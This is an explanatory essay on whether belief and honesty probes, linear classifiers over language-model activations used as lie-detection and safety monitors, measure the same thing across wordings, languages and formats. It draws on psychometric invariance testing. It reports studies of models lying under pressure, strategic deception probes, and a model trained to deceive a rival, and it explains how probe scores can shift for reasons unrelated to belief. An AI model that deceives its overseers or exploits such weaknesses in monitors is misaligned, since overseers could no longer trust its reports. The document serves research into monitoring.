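# Measurement invariance of belief and honesty probes in language models

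## What belief and honesty probes are, and what they are supposed to measure

Belief and honesty probes are small classifiers that compute a score from a language model's internal activations, the numbers it produces while processing text. Researchers take the score as a sign that a statement is true, that the model treats it as true, or that the model is lying. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a frozen network holds and where. They have since turned probes into safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts, partly because probing activations takes less compute than running another language model over the whole output.

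In psychometrics, the study of psychological testing, an instrument has measurement invariance when people with the same level of a trait get the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. A depression questionnaire lacks it if equally depressed men and women score differently. For a probe, the equivalent of a group is the condition in which a statement is presented, meaning its wording, language, prompt format and situation. If an honesty score rises when the questions are in French, the model may be more honest in French, or the probe may behave differently on French text.

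### How a model turns text into activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through many layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) illustrates this process with the prompt "New Orleans is in". In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "in" picks up something about "New" and "Orleans". A small neural network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. For this prompt, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

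Activations are the vectors a model computes at each token and layer. A ten-token sentence in a forty-layer model yields about four hundred of them, each thousands of numbers long, so a researcher building a probe has to choose which ones to read. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose by experiment. They ran a Llama-2 model on a prompt ending in the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, saved the activations, and pasted them one at a time into a run on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. If a pasted vector shifted the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", it must have carried information relevant to the verdict. This happened at the city's name, and also at the end of the statement and the full stop after it, where the model seems to store a summary of the whole sentence. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they then read the full stop at layer 15.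 Other researchers average over all tokens, so two "truth probes" may read different parts of the model's activations.

### How a linear probe reads them

Call the chosen activation h. A linear probe computes

s = w·h + b

where w is a vector as long as h and b is a single number. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of w by the matching entry of h and adds up the results. A sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, so that s = 0 becomes 0.5 and s = 2 becomes about 0.88. In a truth probe, w is the truth direction: the further an activation lies along it, the "truer" the probe rates the statement.

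To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on a few hundred or thousand statements with known labels, saves h for each, and looks for a w and b that separate the labels. Logistic regression adjusts w and b until the probabilities p fit the labels as well as possible. The difference-of-means method subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, so w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and needs no optimisation. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with averages of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. Then w = (2, −1), and b = −2.5 puts the zero point halfway between the averages. A new statement with activation (2.5, 1) scores 5 − 1 − 2.5 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.82.

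Marks and Tegmark prefer the cruder difference-of-means method because logistic regression can misestimate the truth direction. If a second feature lies at an oblique angle to truth in activation space, logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to reduce the interference. This tilt can improve classification on the training data even though it makes w a worse estimate of the truth direction. In their experiments, difference-of-means probes classified about as accurately as logistic regression, and intervening on the difference-of-means directions had more effect on the model's answers.

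Neither method uses any information about truth beyond the labels. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight probes that earlier work had presented as detectors of truth, lies or deception. All eight were linear and differed mainly in their training data, so what a probe is called depends mostly on what its makers put in the training set.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If two true statements score 4 and 2 and two false ones score 3 and 1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairings, so AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5, a perfect ranking is 1, and a fully reversed ranking is 0. Published values can be very high. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites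 a range of 0.96 to 0.999 for earlier deception probes on held-out cases of strategic deception. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) transferred a truth probe from plain text to chat formatting and still got 0.92 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 on Qwen 3 8B.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged, although a monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed threshold would behave differently.

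### Truth, belief and honesty

The sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false regardless of what a language model represents, because the capital is Canberra. A small model might well represent the sentence as true, and so *believe* it. Whether the model is *honest* depends on how its assertion compares with its belief.

| What the model believes | What it asserts | True? | Honest? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
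| Sydney is the capital | Sydney is the capital | No | Yes (a mistake) |
| Sydney is the capital | Sydney is not the capital | Yes | No |
| Sydney is not the capital | Sydney is the capital | No | No (an ordinary lie) |
| Sydney is not the capital | Sydney is not the capital | Yes | Yes |

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formally distinguish truthful answers from honest ones. Let Y be the thing asked about. The answer y is truthful if and only if Y = y in the actual world. It is honest if and only if y is the most probable value of Y according to the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent has observed. They also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent that is in a position to guess correctly gives honest answers exactly when it gives truthful ones. This makes it harder to train a belief probe.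 On facts that the model knows, labelling by truth and labelling by belief produce the same labels, so the training data cannot determine whether the probe will track truth or belief. If the model is also answering honestly, the honesty labels are the same too.

In practice, accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions as models scale. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, asked models neutral questions to establish what they believed, then pressured them to say something else, for instance in a press statement. Across 27 models, accuracy (whether the belief matched the facts) rose with training compute, with a rank correlation of 0.87, while honesty fell, with a correlation of −0.60. A benchmark that scored only factual correctness would have ranked the larger models as more honest.

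Belief is the hardest of the three to establish because nobody can look it up. For the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues ask about each proposition three times without pressure, add two indirect yes-or-no questions, and record "no belief" if the answers are inconsistent. Von Klinski and colleagues sample five answers from the model in its ordinary assistant role and call a consistent stance its "default belief". They also define lying more broadly. They count a model playing a flat-earther as lying when it says the Earth is flat, because the statement contradicts its default belief, whereas MASK excludes obvious role play. Both procedures infer belief from behaviour, and *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that several different belief states can produce the same behaviour. The belief measurements used to evaluate probes therefore have validity problems of their own.

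Some critics doubt that language models have beliefs to measure. Murray Shanahan argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the system earns the reward. Evolution rewarded reproduction, and humans still came to track the truth, at least some of the time. They favor looking inside the model because researchers can inspect and edit every activation, whereas the standard ways of eliciting beliefs from people, such as offering bets, don't work on a system that cannot collect the winnings. They leave mostly open the question of who the believer is. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that it could be the base model, the model with a particular system prompt, or the model with a whole conversation behind it. If different personas hold different beliefs,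 a probe whose reading changes with the persona may be working correctly.

### Reliability and construct validity

Psychometricians judge an instrument by its reliability and its construct validity. Reliability is the consistency and precision of its scores. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) repeats the standard caution that high reliability is necessary for high validity but not sufficient. Construct validity concerns whether the instrument measures the construct, or unobserved property, that its users have in mind. Shepard (2016) quotes the American professional standards for testing, which tie validity to the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. On that view, a probe is valid only for particular uses, so one that accurately sorts statements about cities could still be unsuitable for detecting lies.

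For language models, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) counts agreement across prompts with the same meaning as part of reliability. Probes can lack this agreement. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built difference-of-means directions for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model detects that it is being tested. The task text stayed fixed and only the framing around it varied. Directions from the same pair of framings but different halves of the items were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. Directions from different framings had an average similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. More test items would not have revealed this dependence on framing. These probes concern evaluation awareness, but researchers build truth directions the same way.

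A high AUROC doesn't establish that a probe is valid either, as Klein (2026) proves in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. In the proof's example, T is 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and N is the same for the food. Two scores, s₁ = T and s₂ = T + 0.5N, are used to detect praise of the service. Reviews that praise the service get at least 1 under s₂, and all others get at most 0.5, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. But s₂ also changes whenever the opinion of the food changes. This happens with real probes too. Klein trained service probes on data in which the two opinions agreed 90 percent of the time. Among probes on Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically equivalent to the best in AUROC, rewriting only the food part of a review changed the service score by 54 to 83 percent of the gap between good and bad service.

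Besides truth, a truth probe is most likely to pick up the probability the model assigns to the text. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about which country a city is in, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log of that probability. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that probes may also pick up agreement with the persona the model is playing and compliance with instructions.

### Four standards for a belief-like representation

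Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief. Each comes in degrees.

*Accuracy* requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Otherwise, true beliefs can't explain the model's success, and there is little reason to speak of beliefs. But usable test sets contain only settled facts, so the true statements in them are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that scientists accept. Accuracy alone can't show which of these properties a probe tracks. Early probes that relied on it alone failed on statements with the word "not" added.

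*Coherence* requires that the decoded beliefs fit together, by logic or by the rules of probability, and that rephrasing a sentence not change the decoded belief. For example, a probe should give the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers, because they know that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd without knowing which. But coherence alone is too weak a criterion, because a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can pass the same checks.

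*Uniformity* requires that one decoding scheme work across subject areas, so that a probe developed on cities also works on numbers or job applicants. Without it, a probe can't help with the questions for which nobody has labels. *Use* requires that the model draw on the representation when producing its output. Researchers test this by editing the activation along the truth direction and checking whether the answers change accordingly.

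In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested large models against all four criteria. They report high accuracy, only moderate coherence, reliable changes in behaviour after steering, and truth directions that are consistent across domains if the training data are diverse.

Two of these standards require invariance, though not by that name. Coherence under rephrasing requires the score to stay the same when the wording changes but the belief does not. Uniformity requires the same w and b to keep working when the domain changes. Herrmann and Levinstein note that if a model stored truth along one axis but flipped its sign with the subject matter, that would count as two decoding schemes. A fixed probe could then have an AUROC of 0 in the new domain while a refitted one had an AUROC of 1.

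However, the standards are loose as tests. They set no limit on how far a score may drift between paraphrases. They don't distinguish a wording that raises all scores equally from one that makes the probe less sensitive to truth. They also assume that the belief is the same in both conditions. That assumption is safe in the cup and dog examples, but much less so when the model is playing a role or has a reason to lie. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) makes a similar point about behavioural tests, noting that a set developed for English legal questions may not measure the same construct in multilingual medicine.

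When a probe's scores change between conditions, the model's belief or honesty may have changed, or only the way the scores relate to it. If only that relation has changed, how much can an honesty evaluation based on those scores still establish?

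## How psychometricians test for measurement invariance

Psychometricians face the same ambiguity whenever two groups of people score differently on a questionnaire. Their standard definition of measurement invariance comes from Gideon Mellenbergh, and Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, worked out much of the theory behind it. Let X be the scores, ξ (the Greek letter xi) the level of the construct, and g the group. The scores are measurement invariant with respect to that grouping if

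F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

for every level and every group. F is the distribution of the scores, and the bar means "given". Once someone knows a person's level of the construct, learning the person's group is no further help in predicting the score.

Invariance requires equally anxious people in two cities to have the same spread of scores as well as the same average. One city can still be more anxious than the other. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, warn against confusing comparable scores with equal ones. Invariance also holds only for a particular grouping. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant across the sexes but not once each sex is divided by age, and concludes that invariance "can never be finally established in practice".

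*A Review and Synthesis of the Measurement Invariance Literature* (Vandenberg and Lance, 2000) sets out a widely cited sequence of tests and calls invariance a "logical prerequisite" for comparing groups. But most psychologists skip the tests. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues, 2023) found 929 comparisons in articles with open data, only 4 percent of which the original researchers had tested for invariance.

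### A factor model for several groups

Nobody can observe ξ, so nobody can check the definition directly. The usual way around this is to ask several questions that all depend on the same ξ and to model how the answers vary together. For item i in group g, the model is

x = τ + λξ + ε

where τ (tau) is the intercept, the score expected when ξ is zero, and λ (lambda) is the loading, the number of points the score rises when ξ rises by one. The residual ε covers everything else that affects the answer. Each item has its own τ and λ, and these may differ between groups. If a group has mean α and variance ψ on the construct, and the residual has mean zero and variance θ, the model predicts that

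- the item's average is τ + λα,
- its variance is λ²ψ + θ,
- its covariance with another item j is λᵢλⱼψ.

Software looks for parameter values that bring these predictions as close as possible to the averages, variances and covariances in the data. The method is called multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis.

Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, tested a translated mood questionnaire for measurement invariance. They had 540 students in Minnesota and 598 in Nanjing rate their current mood from 1 to 5 on five adjectives (nervous, worried, jittery, tense and distressed). Total scores averaged 11.3 in Minnesota and 9.6 in Nanjing.

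The Minnesota students may have been in a worse mood, which would mean a higher α. But a higher τ would also raise their scores, for instance if "jittery" is a milder word than its Chinese translation. With a loading of 1, half a point of α and half a point of τ have the same effect on an item's average, so one item can't separate the two explanations. Five items can help, because a real difference in mood should affect all of them in proportion to their loadings, while one bad translation should affect only one. The gaps ran from 0.20 points on "tense" to 0.43 on "worried". The invariance tests check whether gaps this uneven are compatible with equal intercepts.

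### Configural, metric, scalar and strict invariance

Researchers fit a series of models, each with more parameters held equal across groups than the one before.

| Level | Equal across groups | What researchers may compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | Which items depend on which construct | No numerical values |
| Metric | Also the loadings λ | Covariances and unstandardized regression slopes |
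| Scalar | Also the intercepts τ | Also the average level of the construct |
| Strict | Also the residual variances θ | Also individual observed scores |

Under metric invariance, a one-unit increase in ξ changes the expected item score by the same amount in both groups. A researcher could then compare how much an hour of lost sleep worsens mood in Minnesota and Nanjing, but could not compare average mood, because the intercepts might differ. Under scalar invariance, the difference between two groups' average scores on an item is λ(α₁ − α₂), so it comes entirely from the construct.

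Loadings are often invariant across groups when intercepts are not. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* compares Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples and finds metric invariance for every scale but scalar invariance for none. The paper therefore treats the correlations as comparable and urges caution about the averages.

Psychometricians disagree about whether strict invariance matters. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied researchers don't test it, because comparing average levels of the construct doesn't require it. Wu, Li and Zumbo call it necessary for comparing constructs at all, and Meredith considers it essential for anyone who uses tests in practice. I think much of the disagreement arises because they have different uses for the scores in mind.

 

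Suppose equally able applicants from two groups all have an expected score of 50, and an employer hires anyone who scores above 60. If the residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 in the first group and 10 in the second, the employer will hire 2.3 percent of the first group and 15.9 percent of the second. A researcher comparing average ability would correctly find no difference, but applicants from the second group would be much more likely to be hired.

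### How researchers compare the models

Every added constraint makes the fit worse or leaves it unchanged, so researchers need a rule for how much worsening to accept. The traditional measure is chi-square (χ²), which grows with both the sample size and the gap between the model's predictions and the data. If the constraints are true, the increase in χ² follows a known distribution, with degrees of freedom (df) equal to the number of constraints. In Meredith's example, 86 women and 71 men took twelve cognitive tests. Requiring the residual variances to be equal for both sexes raised χ² by 8.04 with two degrees of freedom. If the variances were truly equal, an increase at least that large would occur 1.8 percent of the time.

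In a large sample, however, even a trivial difference between groups produces a significant χ². Many researchers therefore use indices that adjust for sample size. Two common ones, in their basic form, are

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × N)]

where N is the sample size and the subscript 0 marks a null model in which the items are unrelated. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 at best, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is 0 at best.

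The most popular limit comes from Cheung and Rensvold (2002), who examined twenty indices on simulated two-group data and recommended keeping the constraints unless CFI falls by more than 0.01. Jorgensen, Kite and colleagues (2018), in *Permutation Randomization Methods for Testing Measurement Equivalence and Detecting Differential Item Functioning*, note that this limit was chosen only to control false alarms. Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, simulated data that lacked invariance and arrived at a limit of 0.002, so a fall in CFI of 0.006 would pass under the first rule but fail under theirs. For RMSEA, Jorgensen and colleagues cite recommended limits of 0.005 to 0.015, depending on the sample and the level of invariance tested.

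The Minnesota and Nanjing data help show why no single limit on the change in CFI works. The null model's χ² was 1,551.74 with 20 degrees of freedom, so the denominator in the CFI formula is about 1,532. Metric invariance for five items in two groups adds four constraints. For CFI to fall by 0.01, χ² must rise by about 4 + 15.3 = 19.3. If the loadings are equal, that happens by chance less than once in a thousand tests. With a tenth of the students, the denominator would be about 153, and a rise of 5.5 would be enough, which happens by chance about 24 percent of the time. The ordinary χ² test has a threshold of 9.5 and a false alarm rate of 5 percent in both cases. Jorgensen and colleagues also found inflated error rates in smaller samples when they simulated tests with fixed limits.

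Instead of relying on a fixed cutoff for the fall in CFI, a researcher can use a permutation test. The researcher shuffles the group labels among the participants, refits the models and records the fall in CFI, repeating this many times. Shuffled groups differ only by chance, so the results show how far CFI would fall in this sample if invariance held. The researcher then checks whether the real fall is unusually large by comparison. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* describes a related approach that simulates new cutoffs for each model and dataset.

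The choice of criterion may affect published conclusions. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, reviewed a year of articles and found that those reporting alternative fit indices also reported higher levels of invariance. Researchers may switch to a more lenient index when the χ² test rejects invariance, though the correlation can't establish that.

Researchers judge the configural model by its overall fit, which raises a separate problem. In *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, Hayduk (2016) complains that researchers too readily accept configural models that fail a proper test. Reise and colleagues, for example, proceeded with a model whose χ² was more than seven times its degrees of freedom, because its other fit indices were adequate. Jorgensen and colleagues reply, in effect, that a model can be slightly wrong in the same way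 for both groups, so its χ² will be significant in a large sample even though the groups don't differ. Their point about invariance is fair, but a model that is wrong for every group is still a poor guide to what ξ means.

### Item response theory and differential item functioning

A straight line describes a yes-or-no item poorly, because the probability of a "yes" can't go above 1. The true curve flattens towards both ends. Meredith describes how groups from different parts of the range could show different loadings in a linear model, even if the same curve applied to everyone. On a standard logistic curve, the slope is 0.25 in the middle and about 0.10 two units higher, so a group clustered at the higher level would seem to have a much weaker loading.

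Item response theory models the curve itself. In the two-parameter logistic model, the probability of a "yes" is

P(X = 1 | ξ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ξ − b)))

The difficulty b is the level of ξ at which the probability of a "yes" is one half. The discrimination a sets how steeply that probability rises with ξ at that level. The one-parameter model uses the same a for every item, so items differ only in b. Discrimination corresponds roughly to a loading, and difficulty to an intercept.

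An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people with the same ξ but from different groups have different probabilities of answering "yes". DIF is uniform if only b differs, so that one group is less likely to say "yes" at every ξ. It is non-uniform if a differs, so that the gap changes with ξ and can reverse.

| Level of ξ | Group 1 (a = 1, b = 0) | Group 2, uniform DIF (a = 1, b = 1) | Group 2, non-uniform DIF (a = 2, b = 0) |
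| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

In the non-uniform case, if ξ is spread symmetrically around zero in both groups, half of each group says "yes", so comparing the overall rates would miss the DIF.

Researchers can also look for DIF by adding the group to the factor model as a predictor:

x = τ + λξ + βg + ε

A nonzero β means that group membership changes the answer even at a fixed ξ, which is uniform DIF. Detecting non-uniform DIF requires adding the product of ξ and g as another term. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, this approach needs smaller samples than fitting a separate model to each group.

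Meredith suspects that item bias usually arises from a second latent variable that the test makers did not intend to measure. For example, word problems in an arithmetic test also require reading. If two groups are equally good at arithmetic but one reads better, the word problems will show DIF and the bare sums won't.

### Anchor items

The construct has no natural unit or zero point, so researchers have to set them. To put two groups on one scale, they assume that at least one item, called the anchor, works identically in both groups.

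Reise and colleagues used "nervous" as the anchor, setting its loading to 1 in both groups. "Distressed" then had a loading of 1.10 in Minnesota and 1.57 in Nanjing, while the other three items had similar loadings in the two groups. With "distressed" as the anchor, the loading of "nervous" would be 1/1.10 = 0.91 in Minnesota and 1/1.57 = 0.64 in Nanjing, and the other three loadings would shrink by the same factors. Four items would then appear to have DIF instead of one, even though both versions fit the data equally well.

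Fixing the variance of ξ at 1 in each group doesn't solve the problem. With "nervous" as the anchor, the estimated variances were 0.68 and 0.29. Forcing both to 1 would give "nervous" loadings of about 0.82 and 0.54, even if the word were related to ξ in the same way in both cities.

Finding items with differential item functioning (DIF) is circular because researchers need a common scale to identify them, but need items without DIF to build that scale. Researchers can try each item as the anchor and look for the largest set of items that agree. Leitgöb and colleagues describe two other methods. The alignment method assumes that most parameters are equal and a few are not. Bayesian approximate invariance assumes that all the differences are small, and pulls them towards zero without forcing them to equal zero. These methods avoid relying on one arbitrary item, but they still depend on an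 assumption about the items as a whole.

Some differential item functioning (DIF) procedures match people on their total score. This is not a reliable substitute for matching them on the latent variable ξ, because two people with the same total may have different levels of ξ, and the total may itself include biased items. Meredith and Roger Millsap criticized the practice in *On the Misuse of Manifest Variables in the Detection of Measurement Bias* (1992).

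Some bias is invisible to all of these methods. Suppose that every item's intercept rises by c times its loading in one group. The item averages become

τ + cλ + λα = τ + λ(α + c)

which is exactly what the model predicts if the group's average level of the construct rises by c. If all five Chinese adjectives were stronger than the English ones to the same degree, students in Nanjing would look calmer than they were, and the questionnaire could still pass every test. The same blind spot matters for probes, since one probe scores every statement.

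### Partial invariance and the size of the bias

Maassen and colleagues ran 174 invariance tests. Only 26 percent reached scalar invariance, and 58 percent failed completely. When a scale fails, researchers can drop the faulty items. For example, the international version of the PANAS, a mood questionnaire, leaves out items whose meaning varies between cultures, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Student Notebook*.

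Psychometricians can also settle for partial invariance, letting the biased items have different parameters in each group while holding the rest equal. To find those items, they often use modification indices, which estimate how much releasing a given constraint would lower χ². They release the constraint with the largest index, refit the model and repeat until the fit is acceptable. Each index assumes that the remaining constraints are correct, so when several items are biased, the search can release the wrong constraints.

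Some methodologists consider two items with equal loadings and intercepts enough for comparing averages. Leitgöb and colleagues cite studies that found partial invariance insufficient and a more recent simulation in which it worked under various conditions. In a five-item scale, the two-item minimum would let a comparison rest on two items even if the other three gave a different result. Putnick and Bornstein found that about a third of tests reported partial invariance. They recommend a simple check, which *Mental Health Disparities Mediating Increased Risky Sexual Behavior in Sexual Minorities* describes in a comparison of male and female twins. The researcher fits one model with all items held equal across groups and another with the faulty items freed, then sees whether the conclusions change.

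A significant test result also doesn't show how large the bias is. The total scores in Minnesota and Nanjing differed by 1.7 points. If the intercept for one adjective were half a point higher in Minnesota, that difference would account for 29 percent of the gap. An intercept difference of 0.05 would account for only 3 percent, but would still be statistically significant in a large enough sample.

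In 2011, Christopher Nye and Fritz Drasgow proposed d_MACS, an effect size for how differently an item functions in two groups. It is the root-mean-square difference between the groups' expected item scores at the same level of the latent trait ξ, averaged over one group's distribution of ξ and divided by the item's standard deviation. For an item with a standard deviation of 1, an intercept difference of 0.3 gives a d_MACS of 0.3. A loading difference of 0.3 gives the same value if ξ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but it doesn't change the group's average score. Someone comparing averages therefore also needs the signed difference, summed over all the items, because a bias of +0.3 on one item and −0.3 on another leaves the average total unchanged.

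## Applying invariance tests to probe scores

In the mood questionnaire, the students were the persons, the adjectives were the items and the two cities were the groups. These roles have no obvious equivalents in a probe study, which involves models, probes, languages and propositions (a proposition is what a statement asserts, regardless of its wording). The researcher has to decide which of these to treat as persons, and that choice defines the construct, written η (eta) from here on. If propositions are the persons, η is the degree to which one model takes each proposition to be true. If models are the persons, η is a trait of a whole model, such as how honest it tends to be.

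### Three ways to set up the test

| Design | Person | Item | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel wordings | A proposition | One wording of it, scored by a single probe | None; the comparison is between wordings |
| Several probes | A proposition | One probe's score | A language or prompt format |
| Many models | A model | A statement | A language or prompt format |

Psychologists sometimes write several versions of a test, called parallel forms, so that people can take it more than once. The parallel-wordings design treats paraphrases in the same way. A researcher writes a few hundred propositions in three wordings, A, B and C, and scores them all with one probe. If the variance of η is set to 1, the loading for wording A follows from the covariances:

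λ_A² = cov(A, B) × cov(A, C) / cov(B, C)

Suppose the covariance is 4 for wordings A and B, and 1 for each of the other two pairs. The loadings are then 2, 2 and 0.5, so the probe is only a quarter as sensitive to truth in wording C. When the loadings are equal, any difference in average score between wordings is a difference in intercept, because every wording expresses the same propositions. This assumes that rewording doesn't change the belief, which is reasonable for "Paris is in France" and "France contains Paris", but not for a sentence the model produces while playing a flat-earther.

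The design with several probes is the closest to the mood questionnaire. Five probes trained on different data replace the five adjectives, and English and French replace Minnesota and Nanjing. If one probe's scores fall in French while the other four stay the same, that probe has differential item functioning. If all five fall in proportion to their loadings, the fall is attributed to η.

That attribution is riskier for probes than for adjectives, because the probes read the same activations. In a given condition, write the activation as

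h = m + ηv + e

where η is +1 for propositions the model believes and −1 for those it disbelieves, m is the midpoint between the two average activations, v is half the difference between them, and e is everything else. A linear probe then gives

s = w·h + b = (w·m + b) + (w·v)η + w·e

so its intercept is τ = w·m + b and its loading is λ = w·v. Now suppose that French text moves every activation a little way along v, for reasons that have nothing to do with belief. If m changes by cv, each probe's intercept changes by c(w·v), or c times its loading, which is the one pattern of bias that invariance tests can't detect. Five mistranslated adjectives would produce it only by coincidence, whereas one shift in the activations produces it in every linear probe that reads them.

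Probes with similar w also share the noise in e, so a fitted factor can reflect that noise instead of the construct. Using probes from different layers helps somewhat, but a better safeguard is to include an indicator that isn't a probe, such as the language model's answer to a neutral question. In a related comparison, *Don't Ask* (2026) correlates models' numeric self-ratings with probe scores for the same concepts.

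The many-models design resembles ordinary educational testing, and researchers already use it on models' answers. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, treat about 100 models as test-takers and translated benchmark questions as items. Probe scores, however, don't come from a common instrument, because activations differ in length and meaning from model to model and each model needs its own probe. In *Did you lie?*, even fine-tuned versions of the same base model get separately trained detectors. If one model scores lower than another, it may be less honest or it may just have a worse probe.

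There are also few language models to serve as persons. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits statistical models with up to four factors to the answers of 134 language models on 5,055 items. The largest has four loadings and an intercept per item, so about 25,000 item parameters are estimated from 134 response patterns. The main analysis therefore uses a simpler two-stage method, which passes a check against the largest model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) has only 25 language models. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.75, even before accounting for the fact that models from one developer are hardly independent.

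The usual question in an honesty evaluation is whether a model is less honest in one condition than in another, and the several-probes design is the most direct way to answer it. The many-models design suits claims about rankings.

### Why a single probe score is not enough

Most studies apply one probe at a time. Suppose a probe gives true statements an average score of +2 in English and false ones −2, and that the averages in French are +0.5 and −3.5. The loading may still be 2, with an intercept that is 1.5 lower in French. Or the probe may work as before, but the model is more sceptical in French, so that η is 0.75 lower for every statement. If η is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones in English, the French scores are then 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 and 2 × (−1.75) = −3.5. Both explanations predict the same scores from this probe, so collecting more statements won't distinguish them.

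Counting parameters leads to the same conclusion. If η is unknown, one probe yields a mean and a variance in each condition, plus a covariance between conditions if the propositions are the same. The model has a loading, an intercept, a residual variance, and a mean and variance of η in each condition, plus the covariance between the two sets of beliefs, for a total of eleven unknowns. Setting the scale in one condition removes two, which leaves nine unknowns to estimate from at most five numbers.

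Using more probes as indicators solves part of the problem. Within one condition, two probes provide two variances and one covariance, which is too few to estimate two loadings and two residual variances. Three probes provide six variances and covariances, just enough to estimate six parameters. Four provide ten for eight parameters, so the model's fit can be tested. These counts assume that the probes' residuals are independent.

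The other way out is to treat η as known, with +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The loading is then half the gap between the two averages, and the intercept is their midpoint. In the French example these are 2 and −1.5. The regression test for DIF can check both at once, with truth labels in place of the latent trait:

s = τ + λη + βg + γηg + ε

Here g is 0 for English and 1 for French, β is the shift in the intercept, and γ is the change in the loading. The test works with a single probe only because it rules out the sceptical French model by assumption.

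### Truth labels and what the model knows

Truth labels can stand in for belief only if the model knows the facts. Suppose the English probe also works perfectly in French, with a loading of 2 and an intercept of 0, but the model is wrong about 10 percent of the true statements and 10 percent of the false ones. The statements labelled true then average 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6, and the estimated loading falls from 2 to 1.6. If the model instead believes all the true statements and 20 percent of the false ones, the averages are 2 and −1.2. The estimated loading is again 1.6, and the estimated intercept rises from 0 to 0.4. The model's factual errors can therefore look like a failure of metric or scalar invariance.

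Marks and Tegmark reduced this risk by using simple statements whose truth values their models had very likely learned. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) defines truth as agreement with the correct label. Its harder tasks include equations with three operations and counts over lists of cities. When a probe does badly on these tasks, the probe may have failed, or the model may not have computed the correct answer.

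A researcher can screen for knowledge by asking neutral questions in each language and keeping the propositions that the model consistently gets right. Screening won't work in a condition that gives the model a reason to lie, since its answers there no longer reveal its beliefs. The researcher then has to measure the beliefs in a neutral condition and assume that they are the same in the condition with a reason to lie.

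Even when the model certainly has the relevant information, the labels may fit more than one construct. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a game in which a model should tell a secret bit (0 or 1) to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer always match, so a probe trained on ally trials could be tracking either one. With a rival they are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must sum to 1. In a Gemma-2-9B model trained by reward to play the game, the final-layer ally-trained probe scored 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. Probes trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 for the true bit. But the prompt states the bit outright, so these probes may be detecting a stored copy of the prompt, which is weak evidence of a belief.

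### Matched statements and held-out scores

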